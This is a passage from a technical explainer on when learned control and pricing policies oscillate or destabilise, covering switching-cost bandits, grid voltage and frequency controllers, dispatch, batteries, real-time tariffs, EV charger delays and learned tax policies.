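An algorithm that is still learning which action is best incurs extra loss if it changes actions rarely. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) calculated this extra loss for a simple problem called an adversarial bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of a few actions and sees only that action's loss, a number between 0 and 1. The losses can follow any sequence fixed in advance. Each switch between actions adds 1 to the learner's total loss. The learner's regret is that total minus the total loss of the best single action.

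Over T decisions, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee grows as T^(1/2) without switching costs and, apart from logarithmic factors, as T^(2/3) with them. For a year of hourly decisions (T = 8,760), the two terms are about 94 and 425, ignoring constants.

A learner can easily reach the higher rate by holding each action for a block of B rounds. It then switches at most T/B times, once per block. An ordinary bandit algorithm that treats each block as one round has a regret of about B·√(T/B) = √(TB). Setting B = T^(1/3) balances this regret against the switching cost, making both about T^(2/3).

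To prove that no learner can do much better, Dekel and colleagues constructed losses that drift up and down together for all actions, with one action always slightly better. For example, a learner that tries one price in May and another in June cannot tell whether the price or the season caused the difference. Only comparisons close to a switch are informative, so learning requires switches. They also proved that an algorithm that guarantees a regret of T^α before switching costs can be forced to switch about T^(2(1−α)) times. At α = 1/2, the best rate without switching costs, that is nearly every round.

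Gan (2026) showed in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* that the exact rate for a fixed number of actions is (T/log T)^(2/3), so holding one action through each fixed block is not quite optimal. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random within each block and gives more weight to the losses observed around a switch.

These results matter for a pricing algorithm that keeps learning after release, because it receives feedback only on the price it charged. By contrast, the owner of a small battery that trades at published market prices can calculate afterwards what another trading rule would have earned. With such full information, regret grows only as T^(1/2), even when each switch carries a penalty. In both cases, the theorem covers worst-case losses and compares the learner with one fixed action, which is a low standard for a tariff that should change between day and night.

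The theorem does not cover the loss a holding time causes for a frozen policy, because a frozen policy no longer learns. That loss depends on how fast the best action changes. In the earlier revenue example, suppose the best price rises steadily from 44 to 56 over a day. A utility that can forecast this and holds the price at 50 is never more than 6 away from the best price, and it loses only about 0.5% of its revenue.

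## Does a smooth policy keep a power grid stable?

Smoothness alone does not keep a grid stable. A voltage controller with a perfectly linear response can still drive the voltage into ever larger swings, because stability also depends on how strongly the grid reacts to each action. Researchers have proved exact conditions under which learned controllers settle, but the proofs use simplified grid models and the accompanying experiments are simulations.

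Grids need decisions on two time scales. Within seconds, controllers correct the voltage, which varies from place to place, and the frequency of the alternating current, which is nearly the same everywhere and falls when consumption exceeds generation. Over minutes to days, operators handle dispatch, which means deciding which power stations run, how much each generates and when batteries charge. The main danger in fast control is a loop that amplifies its own corrections, while in dispatch it is a schedule that the equipment cannot follow or that wears the equipment out.

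### How steep can a voltage controller be?

Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can raise or lower the local voltage. They do this with reactive power, which flows back and forth between the equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Take a single connection point, which engineers call a bus, and let e(t) be its voltage minus the target. The controller lowers its reactive power by u(e(t)) at each step, and each unit of reactive power changes the voltage by x:

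e(t+1) = e(t) − x·u(e(t))

Suppose the controller does nothing when the error is zero. For any other error, let s be the average slope of its response between zero and that error, so that u(e) = s·e. Then

e(t+1) = (1 − x·s)·e(t)

The error shrinks if 1 − x·s lies between −1 and 1, so s must lie between 0 and 2/x. A controller whose slope is always positive and below 2/x therefore makes every error shrink. If a controller's slope at the target is above 2/x, small errors grow, however smooth its response. The thermostat in the first section had the same limit, with b in place of x.

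With x = 0.5, the limit on the slope is 4. A straight-line controller with a slope of 3 turns a voltage error of 4% into −2%, then 1%, then −0.5%. With a slope of 5, the error grows from 4% to −6%, then 9%, then −13.5%. The usual standard allows a deviation of 5%, so the steeper controller exceeds it with its first correction.

Limiting how fast the inverter can change its reactive power stops this growth but not the oscillation. If the inverter can change it by at most 0.05 units per step, the steeper controller takes the error from 4% to 1.5%. Like the two-setting thermostat, it then keeps moving the error back and forth between −1% and 1.5%. Late readings make the stability condition stricter, and a delay of one step halves the limit on the controller's slope from 4 to 2.

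### Many controllers on one network

On a real network, each inverter also moves the voltage at its neighbours' buses. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, write this as

v(t+1) = v(t) − X·u(v(t))

where v is the list of voltage errors and the matrix X holds the effect of every inverter on every bus. They prove that small disturbances die out if each controller's slope is positive and below its own limit kᵢ, and the limits together satisfy

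diag(k) ≺ 2X⁻¹

Here diag(k) is the diagonal matrix of the limits, and the symbol means that 2X⁻¹ − diag(k) is positive definite, the matrix equivalent of a number being positive. With one bus, the condition reduces to k < 2/x.

Controllers that are each stable on their own can become unstable when they act together. In a small example from the paper, a unit of reactive power from each inverter moves the voltage at its own bus by 0.20 for one inverter and 0.97 for the other, and moves the voltage at the other's bus by −0.16. Without these cross-effects, the slope limits would be 10 and 2.06, so controllers with slopes of 9 and 1.85 would each shrink their own error by about a fifth per step. With the cross-effects, the same two controllers produce voltage swings that grow by 45% per step.

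The simplest safe choice is to use the same limit at every bus, 2.0 in this example, but that is stricter than necessary at the first bus. Cui and colleagues instead choose separate limits that leave the widest range of controllers to search. Here, those limits are about 7.3 at the first bus and 1.5 at the second.

They tested the method in simulation on a standard 33-bus network. Each controller was a small piecewise-linear neural network that kept its slopes within its own limit and learned only from its own bus. The average penalty, which combined voltage errors with a small weight on control effort, was 0.36, compared with 0.38 when every bus had the same limit and 0.44 for the best linear controllers. The limits therefore left enough freedom to improve on conventional control. Neural networks trained without slope limits made the voltages oscillate widely.

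Another approach is to allow a steep response but move only part of the way towards it. Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, learn a curve φ that gives the best reactive power for each voltage. The inverter then follows

q(t+1) = q(t) + ε·(φ(v(t)) − q(t))

where q is its reactive power and ε is a fraction between 0 and 1. This is the exponential filter from the previous section, with ε in place of 1 − β. If the curve falls with slope L at a single bus, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ε(1 + xL). For x = 0.5 and L = 10, jumping straight to the curve multiplies it by −5, but moving a fifth of the way multiplies it by −0.2.

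For a whole network, Yuan and colleagues prove that the voltages settle from any starting point if φ never rises with voltage and

ε < min{1, 2/(‖X‖L + 1)²}

In the one-bus example, this condition allows steps of up to 0.056, although the exact calculation allows 0.33. The condition is stricter because the proof covers every starting point and every network. With full steps instead, the same proof requires a flatter curve, with ‖X‖L below 0.41. In simulation, the flatter curves fitted the best operating points less well.

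Yuan and colleagues solved an optimization problem using a day of recorded household demand and solar output, then fitted their curves to the solutions. They did not use reinforcement learning, but their guarantee doesn't depend on how a curve was learned, so it would also apply to one learned that way.

### Why frequency control has a different limit

When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. Inverters can help by supplying more power when the frequency is low and less when it is high. For a single generator,

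M·dω/dt = −D·ω − u(ω)

where ω is the frequency's deviation from its target, M is the generator's inertia, D is the damping already in the system and u(ω) is the reduction in the inverter's power. The Lyapunov function V = ½Mω², which acts like the system's energy, proves that the deviation dies out, because

dV/dt = −D·ω² − ω·u(ω)

The first term is negative whenever ω is not zero. The second is never positive if the inverter's response has the same sign as the deviation. The argument holds however steep the response is.

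Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, extend this proof to a network by adding the energy in the power flows between buses. They require each inverter's response to rise with the frequency at its own bus. The guarantee then holds for any network layout and a wide range of starting conditions.

This proof does not depend on smoothness. A response that slopes gently in the wrong direction is smooth, but it adds energy to every disturbance, and the frequency drifts away if the slope is larger than D. A very steep response in the right direction is stable in the model, although it would pass on a lot of sensor noise.

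This analysis sets no upper limit on the slope k because it assumes that the inverter reacts continuously and instantly. If the inverter instead updates once every Δt seconds and responds with u = k·ω, each step multiplies the deviation by about 1 − (D + k)Δt/M. The deviation then shrinks only if k stays below 2M/Δt − D. Updating ten times less often lowers this limit roughly tenfold.

Cui and colleagues simulated a 39-bus model of the New England grid with ten generators. They trained one set of controllers with the required rising shape and another with no restriction. The training loss converged in both cases, but the unrestricted controllers caused large oscillations when used. The researchers attribute these oscillations to training, which can check only a finite number of runs. Each run also lasted only two simulated seconds, so a slowly growing swing may have added very little to the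 loss. The restricted controllers had an 11% lower loss than the best straight-line response.

### What happens when the gain is left free?

These frequency and voltage proofs cover controllers that read a single local measurement. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) presents a test for policies that combine several readings, such as the frequencies of distant generators. An engineer specifies a range for the slope of each action with respect to each reading. An optimization program then searches for a proof that no policy within those ranges can destabilize the grid. If it finds one, the proof covers every such policy, including one that is still learning. Stability here means the total energy of the grid's response stays below a fixed multiple of the disturbance's energy.

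On the same 39-bus grid, the program could certify steeper policies when it had more information:

| Information about the policy | Largest certified sensitivity |
|---|---|
| One overall limit | 0.4 |
| Also which readings each controller ignores | 0.6 |
| Also which slopes are mainly positive or negative | 1.1 |

Jin and Lavaei found the signs of the slopes by monitoring them during training. The certificate for 1.1 therefore holds only while the slopes keep those signs, so someone has to keep checking them.

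During training, the program scaled down the network's weights whenever the policy exceeded the certified limit on its sensitivity. In a typical test, the resulting policies reduced the cost from 50.8 under the existing controller to 23.9. Policies trained without the limit did slightly better at first, but their sensitivity kept growing throughout training. After about 500 training rounds, their performance began to fall, until they had lost all their gains and started to destabilize the grid.

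Freezing the policy early would have avoided this collapse, but an operator who wants the policy to keep learning in service cannot freeze it. An enforced limit is much more useful in that case.

Each of the four guarantees depends on a model that leaves something out:

| Guarantee | What the policy must do | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, voltage | Keep its slopes positive and below the network's limits | Linear power flow, a known network, small errors, constant background demand |
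| Yuan and colleagues, voltage | Follow a curve that never rises, in small enough steps | Linear power flow, constant demand and solar output while the voltage settles |
| Cui and colleagues, frequency | Respond more strongly as the deviation grows | No line losses, constant voltages, immediate response, phase angles less than 90° apart |
| Jin and Lavaei, frequency | Keep every slope within its certified range | A grid that an existing controller already stabilizes, negligible line losses, phase angles at most 60° apart |

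A phase angle measures how far one bus's alternating voltage is ahead of another's, and large differences are a sign that the grid is under stress. The frequency guarantees therefore don't cover the most severe emergencies. None of the four accounts for delayed readings either, although delay lowered every limit on gain in the thermostat examples.

Some of the simulations went beyond these assumptions. Yuan and colleagues used the full power-flow equations instead of the linear version, and the 2020 frequency study used a more detailed generator model and included the electronics that measure frequency. The controllers still settled, which makes the guarantees more credible but does not extend the proofs.

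### What limits a power station's schedule?

In dispatch, equipment limits prevent most chatter. A ramp limit caps how much a power station's output may change from one hour to the next. Minimum up and down times require a station to stay on or off for some hours after each switch. These are the same rate limits and holding times as in the previous section, but here physics and engineering impose them. Starting a station also costs money, and repeated heating and cooling wears it out.

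Unit commitment is the choice of which stations run in each hour. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) studied it in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, using a model of the Irish system with 51 generators and a 72-hour horizon. The most expensive start cost about $46,000, as much as keeping a spare unit running for 15 to 46 hours at the typical $1,000 to $3,000 an hour. The start-up cost therefore acts as a penalty on changes of action.

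A policy may still choose a switching action that the rules forbid. The program can override it, but the policy then learns from an action that never happened. The program can instead mask forbidden actions, removing them before the policy chooses. In this study, overriding required 70 to 110 corrections per 72-hour run. Masking eliminated these corrections and lowered the cost, but the schedules were still poor.

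| Scheduler | Average units running | Cost above the optimum | Same, with shortages and surpluses priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 12.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Simple rule: cheapest units first, 10% spare | 13.8 | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| PPO from scratch, with overriding | 27.4 | 51.2% | 112% |
| PPO from scratch, with masking | 25.6 | 40.9% | 55% |
| Imitation of the optimum | 12.9 | −0.9% | 253% |
| Imitation, then cautious training | 14.8 | 2.6% | 5.2% |

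The policies trained from scratch ran about twice as many units as necessary. Pramita and O'Sullivan trace this to random switching during training. PPO made a separate, partly random decision for each unit, so it sometimes switched off one that the system needed. The resulting shortage cost $12,533 per megawatt-hour. Running spare units made sense during training because it protected against these shortages, but the finished policy still ran them at extra cost even though it no longer acted randomly.

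Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers randomly reversed 2% to 20% of the switching decisions while training an efficient policy, it ran 17 to 19 units instead of 15. The policies trained from scratch also beat the simple rule when both acted with the same amount of randomness. The explanation only partly fits a second algorithm, DQN, which learns a value for switching each unit on or off. The number of units it ran grew even with almost no randomness, and varied between 14 and 48 from one saved version to the next. This variation resembles the policy churn described in the first section.

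The best remedy was to imitate the exact solutions and then continue training in small steps with little randomness. Imitation alone looked cheapest only because it left 1.4% of demand unserved. Starting generators cost almost the same under the final policies as under the optimum, so the policies were not switching generators too often. Most of their extra cost came from spare capacity.

### Why dispatch has to look ahead

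Once a policy has chosen which units run, an ordinary optimization program can decide how much each one generates. Solving each hour separately can cause shortages, because ramp limits restrict how much a unit's output can change from one hour to the next.

Suppose demand is 100 MW now and will be 190 MW in an hour. A cheap station can generate up to 120 MW, an expensive one up to 150 MW, and each can increase its output by 50 MW an hour. The cheapest choice for this hour is to take all 100 MW from the cheap station. In the next hour, the cheap station can reach 120 MW but the expensive one can reach only 50 MW, which leaves a shortage of 20 MW. A program that plans for both hours runs the expensive station at 20 MW now and the cheap one at 80 MW. An hour later they can reach 70 MW and 120 MW, which meets the demand exactly.

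Pramita and O'Sullivan compared the two methods using the units that run in the exact optimal solution. Hour-by-hour dispatch left an average shortage of 5.8 MWh per test case and met demand in 80% of cases. Looking four hours ahead almost eliminated the shortages and met demand in every case. A six-hour window did worse because the program assumes that the units now running will stay on, which becomes less accurate further ahead.

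Even with this help, the best learned schedules met demand in only 71% to 78% of cases, with average shortages of 20 to 31 MWh over three days, so they are not reliable enough to run a grid alone. They were more useful for guiding an exact solver. When the researchers kept off only the units that the policy marked as off with high confidence, the solver ran 3.8 to 8.5 times faster and its solutions cost only 0.10% to 0.25% more than the best known. The study assumed perfect forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, so some of the spare capacity it counts as waste would be useful in practice.

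### Batteries that pay for their own wear

A battery used to trade electricity for profit has a linear reward and tends to charge or discharge at full power. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, combined a wear cost with physical limits for a simulated 10 MWh battery, using New York electricity prices from 2020. The wear cost was $10 for every megawatt-hour that passed through the battery. Power could change by at most 20% of its maximum per hour, so going from full charging to full discharging took at least ten hours.

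The program enforced the limits in two layers. A mask removed impossible actions before the policy chose, and a projection step then replaced any remaining impossible request with a possible one. With the mask in place, the projection step made no corrections. Without the mask, it corrected about 2,260 requests per trained policy in the spring test period. With both layers switched off, the battery broke its ramp limit about 23 times. The policies had trained with the mask, so training did not require them to learn the limits. The experiment therefore shows that the layers work, but it does not show that a policy trained without them would behave as badly.

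The wear charge had a much larger effect on profit. The table gives the average profit over two weeks, after subtracting the cost of wear, for February and March 2020 and for the following spring, when prices varied much less.

| Controller | Profit, February–March | Profit, April–June | Energy through the battery, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | $0 | $0 | 0 MWh |
| Plans ahead, ignores wear | −$400 | −$686 | 77.1 MWh |
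| Fixed price thresholds | −$245 | −$259 | 33.5 MWh |
| Plans ahead, counts wear | $37 | $23 | 2.7 MWh |
| PPO, counts wear | $31 | $18 | 2.2 MWh |

The planner that ignored wear earned about $86 from trading in the spring but caused $771 of battery wear. Both controllers that accounted for wear left the battery idle most of the time. The conventional planner earned more than PPO on average, but in the spring the gap was smaller than the variation between PPO's training runs.

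The result depends on the $10 charge, which Chen and colleagues describe as a simple stand-in for wear, not a measured cost of ageing. The charge applies only to the amount of energy, not to reversals, so if reversals do extra damage to a particular battery, they need a separate cost.

### A planner that kept overshooting

Slow decisions can oscillate for the same reason as fast ones. In *Learning Stability of Replay-Based Co-Optimization for Transmission Expansion under Strategic Bidding*, Kanazawa, Hoshino and Furutani (2026) simulated a planner that chose the capacity of two power lines in a 30-bus test network while generating companies learned how to bid. The planner tried to minimize the combined cost of electricity and new lines. Three generators with costs of $50 per megawatt-hour could bid up to twice that.

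At first, the planner learned from only the latest 50 simulated market runs. This sometimes failed when the most powerful generator's bidding policy temporarily got worse. The generator usually bid about $90, but then it bid much less, which made electricity look cheap even with too little line capacity, so the planner cut the capacity.

To avoid this, Kanazawa and colleagues gave the planner a replay memory of 2,000 past runs and a filter that kept only the run with the highest electricity cost among those with similar line capacities. A later spell of bad bidding then no longer led the planner to make poor decisions. However, the filter treats unusually low costs as mistakes, so it would also discard useful data if generators permanently lowered their bids.

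The larger memory created a new oscillation in the planned capacity, which repeatedly rose above its best level and fell below it even while the bids were steady. The old runs in memory came from when the capacity was different, so the planner kept building after it had built enough, then overcorrected. Enlarging the memory to as many as 7,000 runs made the swings bigger. Lowering the planner's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, reduced the swings at every memory size but slowed its progress towards the best capacity.

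The planner resembles the delayed thermostat, with the learning rate as the gain and the age of the runs in memory as the delay. The planner adjusted the capacity once every ten runs, so the average run was about 100 adjustments old in a memory of 2,000 runs and about 350 adjustments old in a memory of 7,000. In the thermostat, a delay 3.5 times as long lowers the largest stable gain by roughly the same factor. The planner is more complicated, but the comparison suggests cutting the learning rate at least in proportion whenever the memory grows.

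The oscillation took place in a planning calculation, and no real power lines were built or dismantled. The danger is that the recommended capacity depends on when someone stops the program. The evidence comes from one small network, and it shows the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

### Evidence from real grids and legal duties

None of these seven studies let a learned policy control a live grid. Several used real data, including household demand, New York prices and the characteristics of Irish power stations, but recorded data does not change in response to a policy's decisions. The studies give good evidence of how instability arises but much weaker evidence of how often it would occur in service. A cautious operator could first run a policy alongside the existing controller without letting the policy act. This would reveal chatter and forbidden requests, but not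 instability that arises only when the policy's own actions change the grid.

Some of these policies will also have to meet legal requirements in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply, meaning that they perform a safety function or that their failure would endanger people or property. This probably includes a policy that disconnects customers to prevent a blackout, but not one that only trades a battery's energy for profit.

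Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must also make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system keeps learning in service, they must address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of systems for electricity supply can assess their own compliance without an outside body. Companies that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor their operation and keep the logs for at least six months.

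The Act sets no numerical limit on oscillation and requires no mathematical proof of stability. A certified slope limit could still serve as evidence of robustness, provided its assumptions fit the grid.

The original text applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Operators therefore need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

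## What happens when a learned policy sets electricity tariffs, taxes or import duties?

An electricity tariff that follows demand can oscillate without any learning, because each price changes the demand that determines the next price. Researchers have proved this in mathematical models where a fixed formula sets the price. The evidence on learned policies is more limited and comes from simulations. None of the studies below used a learned policy to set a real tariff, tax or import duty.

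### A price that chases demand

Suppose a utility sets each hour's price at what it cost to supply the previous hour's demand. Let p(t) be the price in cents per kilowatt-hour. Customers use D − b·p(t) megawatts, so b is the number of megawatts they cut for every extra cent. Each megawatt of demand adds m cents to a base cost c:

p(t+1) = c + m(D − b·p(t))

At one price, p*, the formula returns the same price again. Measured from there, the price follows

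p(t+1) − p* = −m·b·(p(t) − p*)

Each hour, the gap changes sign and its size is multiplied by m·b. The swings therefore die out when m·b is below 1, stay the same size when it equals 1, and grow when it is above 1.

The table uses m = 0.02 and c = 6. D is 1,500 in the first row and 1,900 in the second, so that both tariffs balance at 20 cents and 700 megawatts. Both start at 21 cents, one cent above balance.

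| b | m·b | Price in the next five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 19.2, 20.6, 19.5, 20.4, 19.7 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 18.8, 21.4, 18.3, 22.1, 17.5 |

With b = 60, the formula gives a negative price after 17 hours. A utility could limit the price to between 10 and 30 cents, but the price would then eventually alternate between those limits, and demand would jump between 1,300 and 100 megawatts. This looks like bang-bang control, although nobody chose it and it doesn't maximize any objective.

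A better remedy is to move the price only a fraction α of the way each hour:

p(t+1) = p(t) + α·[c + m(D − b·p(t)) − p(t)]

This multiplies the gap by 1 − α(1 + m·b), which lies between −1 and 1 if

α < 2/(1 + m·b)

For b = 60, the limit on α is 0.91. With α = 0.5, the price goes from 21 to 19.9 and then to 20.01. If customers buy more devices that respond automatically and b rises to 150, the limit falls to 0.5, and the price swings forever with the same α.

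Older data can lower the limit further. If the demand figures are one hour older, the limit for b = 60 falls from 0.91 to 0.83, and if they are a week older, it falls to about 0.02. When m·b is below 1, the swings die out however old the figures are, though it may take them much longer to do so.

### Proofs for real-time pricing

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, proved a more general result that doesn't require supply and demand curves to be straight lines. In their model, a grid operator predicts that demand will stay as it was in the last interval and charges customers the cost of supplying one more unit at that demand. The feedback loop is the same if the operator announces the price after each interval and customers expect the last price to continue.

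Their condition uses price elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when the price rises by 1%. The price settles if the elasticity of demand, ignoring its sign, is smaller than the elasticity of supply by at least some fixed proportion at every price. In the example with b = 60, a 1% price rise from 20 cents cuts demand by 1.7% and raises supply by 1.4%, a ratio of 1.2, which equals m·b.

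The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Roozbehani and colleagues also define a generalized elasticity,

(price/quantity)ˡ × slope

where the slope is the change in quantity per unit of price. Ordinary elasticity has l = 1, and l = 0 leaves only the slope, which makes the ratio m·b at every price in the straight-line example. A ratio below 1 for any single choice of l is enough. In one of their examples, the ordinary ratio was 2, but l = 1.5 gave 0.87 and proved that the market was stable.

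Prices can become volatile well before they become unstable. If θ is the largest ratio, the proven upper limit on average volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), so it is four times as high at θ = 0.95 as at 0.8, though actual volatility may be much lower. In a simulated day with prices updated every five minutes, volatility was 51 times as high as in a market where customers did not respond to prices. In a second simulation, where a larger part of demand did not respond to the price, it was 2.3 times as high. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that real-time pricing for a small share of customers should not severely destabilize a grid, but that pricing most customers this way might.

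Prices can oscillate even when customers are not unusually responsive. In *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013) fitted a supply line to New South Wales market data from January 2012 and combined it with an assumed demand curve. In one example, the price oscillated even though a 1% price rise cut total demand by only about 0.44%. The same rise increased supply by about 0.40%, so the ratio of demand response to supply response was 1.09.

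They proved that this direct use of past demand does not settle from every starting price when supply is a straight line and the responsive part of demand has a constant elasticity below 1. As a remedy, they adjust the price in proportion to the last mismatch between scheduled supply and demand:

new price = old price − 2η/(S + B) × mismatch

S and B are the slopes of supply and demand, ignoring sign, and η is between 0 and 1. In the straight-line example, S = 1/m and B = b, so this is the partial adjustment above with α = 2η/(1 + m·b). The limit of 1 on η is therefore equivalent to the limit on α. Convergence is fastest at η = 0.5, where the method still works if the operator's estimate of the customers' response is wrong by up to 50%.

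Both studies leave out much of a real grid, including limits on power lines and generators. Tan and colleagues note that several US utilities already pass hourly wholesale prices on to customers in experimental programmes, so the loop exists in practice. Both studies show when such a loop could become unstable, but neither shows that any of these programmes did.

### What a learned price-setter adds

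In both studies, the price follows a fixed formula and customers follow fixed demand curves, so neither involves learning. A learned policy replaces the cost formula with a response learned in training.

If a policy observes only the last hour's demand and raises the price by k cents for each extra megawatt, the swings die out when k·b is below 1. Unlike m, k need not match the cost of supply. A policy whose swings die out in a simulator can therefore cause growing swings if real customers react more strongly to price than the simulated ones, as with the thermostat in the first section.

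Learning could also solve the problem. A policy that observes both the last price p and the last demand q can work out D as q + b·p. It can then go straight to the balanced price:

new price = (c + m(q + b·p))/(1 + m·b)

This is partial adjustment with α = 1/(1 + m·b). To learn it, the policy needs a simulator with realistic customers and a reward that penalizes swings. Profit alone may not penalize them, since it often changes little when the price is near its best level.

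### Do simulated customers respond to learned tariffs?

Song and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Optimal Pricing of Demand Response*, trained policies to set hourly retail prices for three simulated customers, and later for 30. Part of each customer's demand is fixed. The rest follows a formula:

flexible use = base use × (1 + ξ·(retail price − wholesale price)/wholesale price)

ξ is negative. If ξ is −0.5 and the retail price is 20% above the wholesale price, flexible use falls by 10%. The reward combines the retailer's profit with the customers' bills and their dissatisfaction at using less.

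Customers in this simulator respond to the price, but their response cannot create a feedback loop. The wholesale price is a fixed input, so lower demand does not make electricity cheaper. Each hour's price affects consumption only in that hour, and customers who cut their use do not make up for it later, as they would if they had postponed the laundry. A policy could therefore react very sharply to demand without causing the swings described above.

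Song and Zhao did not measure or penalize price changes. The "stability" they aim for is a limit on how much the policy changes in each training update. Their method learned faster and earned more reward than several standard algorithms, including PPO, in three training runs per method. The learned prices rose at peak times, when wholesale prices were high, and demand fell most at those times. This price variation is useful, but the study provides no evidence about whether the tariff would settle in a market that reacts to it.

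Tolovski (2020), in *Advancing Renewable Electricity Consumption with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more realistic simulator but reported no results. Its customers would be learned policies that manage the energy use of buildings, some with storage. The price-setter's reward would add the price margin and subtract the squared difference between renewable supply and demand. The second term would discourage some harmful swings, because demand that overshoots supply would reduce the reward. The customers' policies would stay fixed while the price-setter trained, and Tolovski deferred the harder test, in which customers keep learning while the price responds to them.

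The proposed safety measure is a limit on the price. This prevents extreme prices, but the price can still alternate constantly between the limits, as in the example with limits of 10 and 30 cents. Tolovski wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet applied such methods outside simulation, because no simulator could reliably estimate their safety and cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists dependence on accurate simulators among the method's main limitations, along with brittleness and sensitivity to training settings.

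### When every car charger responds at once

A straight demand line describes customers who respond gradually, but automatic devices may all switch at the same price or time. Suppose 100,000 car chargers, each using 7 kilowatts, switch on whenever electricity costs less than 20 cents. Other customers use 500 megawatts regardless of price, so the same cost formula gives a price of 16 cents when no cars are charging. All the chargers switch on, demand rises by 700 megawatts, and the next price is 30 cents. They all switch off, the price returns to 16 cents, and the cycle repeats.

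Moving the price gradually makes these swings smaller but cannot end them, because even a tiny change across 20 cents switches all 700 megawatts. It works better if customers have different switching prices. If those prices are spread evenly between 10 and 30 cents, each extra cent switches off only 35 megawatts, so m·b is 0.7 and the price settles at about 22 cents.

Synchronized devices can also strain the grid within minutes. Pod Energy, a charger maker, warns of surges if every home charger switches at the start or end of a common off-peak period, or when power returns after an outage. According to *The future is smart*, by the law firm CMS, the UK government required a random delay in switching to reduce this risk.

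Regulation 11 of the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* requires a charger, by default, to wait for a random time of up to 10 minutes before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. The charger must also support delays of up to 30 minutes and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The owner can cancel the delay, and it does not apply while the charger is providing certain balancing services to the grid. According to the government's guidance for sellers, the regulations cover home and workplace chargers sold in England, Scotland and Wales.

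For the 100,000 cars, the default delay turns an instant jump of 700 megawatts into a rise of about 70 megawatts a minute. A 30-minute delay would reduce the rise to about 23 megawatts a minute. Demand still reaches the same level, so the delay gives power stations time to respond but would not stop the hourly price cycle described above. It would help more where prices change every five minutes, because the cars' response would be spread over at least two prices.

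There is little evidence so far of how well the delay works in practice. An evaluation for the UK government found that in early 2023, makers of over 90% of the charger models on sale reported that their products had the required non-security features. But it described the use of random delays as "immature". The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* has since published draft regulations that would bring the charger rules, with some amendments, into a single framework for smart appliances.

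### Why it is hard to train a tax policy and taxpayers together

When taxpayers also learn, the training itself can become unstable. Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained simulated workers and a government at the same time in *The AI Economist* (2020), and developed the method further in a second paper with the same main title (2021). In the 2021 version, four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. At the start of each of ten tax years, the government sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. It shares the revenue equally among the workers.

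Each change in tax rates changes the workers' rewards, so behaviour that was best before may no longer be. The government also learns from workers who have not finished adapting. For example, it might try a very high tax and collect a lot of revenue because workers haven't yet learned to work less. It then raises taxes further, the workers cut back, and the revenue disappears. Random exploration by both the government and the workers makes the connection between a tax and its effects even harder to learn.

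Another danger is that workers stop trying. Early in training, they act almost at random, and most actions require effort but earn nothing. If the government also takes nearly all their income, doing nothing can look like the best choice.

Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties gradually. In the first stage, which lasted 25 or 50 million steps (the paper gives both figures), workers learned without taxes while the cost of effort rose slowly. Taxes began in the second stage, which lasted a billion steps. The highest rate the government could set rose from 10% to 100% over the first 27 million steps of this stage. A strong entropy bonus also kept the early taxes very random, so that workers learned to respond to many rates before the government began to optimize them. The government's policy also had a lower learning rate than the workers' policy and a tenth as many updates.

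With four workers, the learned taxes raised the product of equality and productivity by over 12% compared with the Saez tax, a standard formula from economic theory. With ten workers, the gain was 8.6%. These results are for the whole training procedure, so the contribution of the gradual tax cap cannot be determined from them.

During training, the cap limits the level of a tax but not how much it changes, and the government's reward contains no penalty for changing the rates. The finished policy could still raise a rate from 0% to 100% between one year and the next. In the pandemic simulation, by contrast, states had to keep each policy level for 28 days.

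The workers' incomes did oscillate. High earners learned to concentrate their income in some years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. Suppose the first 100 coins are taxed at 60% and anything above that at 20%. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total, but one who earns 200 and then nothing pays only 80. If the rates are reversed, the steady earner pays 40 and the other pays 80. US federal income tax rates rise with income, so Zheng and colleagues saw no such behaviour under a schedule modelled on them. The swings are the workers' correct response to the tax schedule, so a government that wants steady incomes would have to change the schedule.

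The 2020 study also tested a learned tax on people who played a similar game online for money. The learned tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez tax and did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. This evidence comes from a simple game rather than a real economy, and the 2021 paper states that the results are not ready for use as real policy.

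### Import duties that hardly affect the reward

In a simulator, the rate a policy chooses can also have too little effect on its reward to favour one rate over another. RICE-N is a climate and economic model in which 27 regions set their savings, emissions cuts, trade and import tariffs. Tariffs are meant to let regions punish others that do too little about climate change, but Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, found that tariffs had almost no punishing effect.

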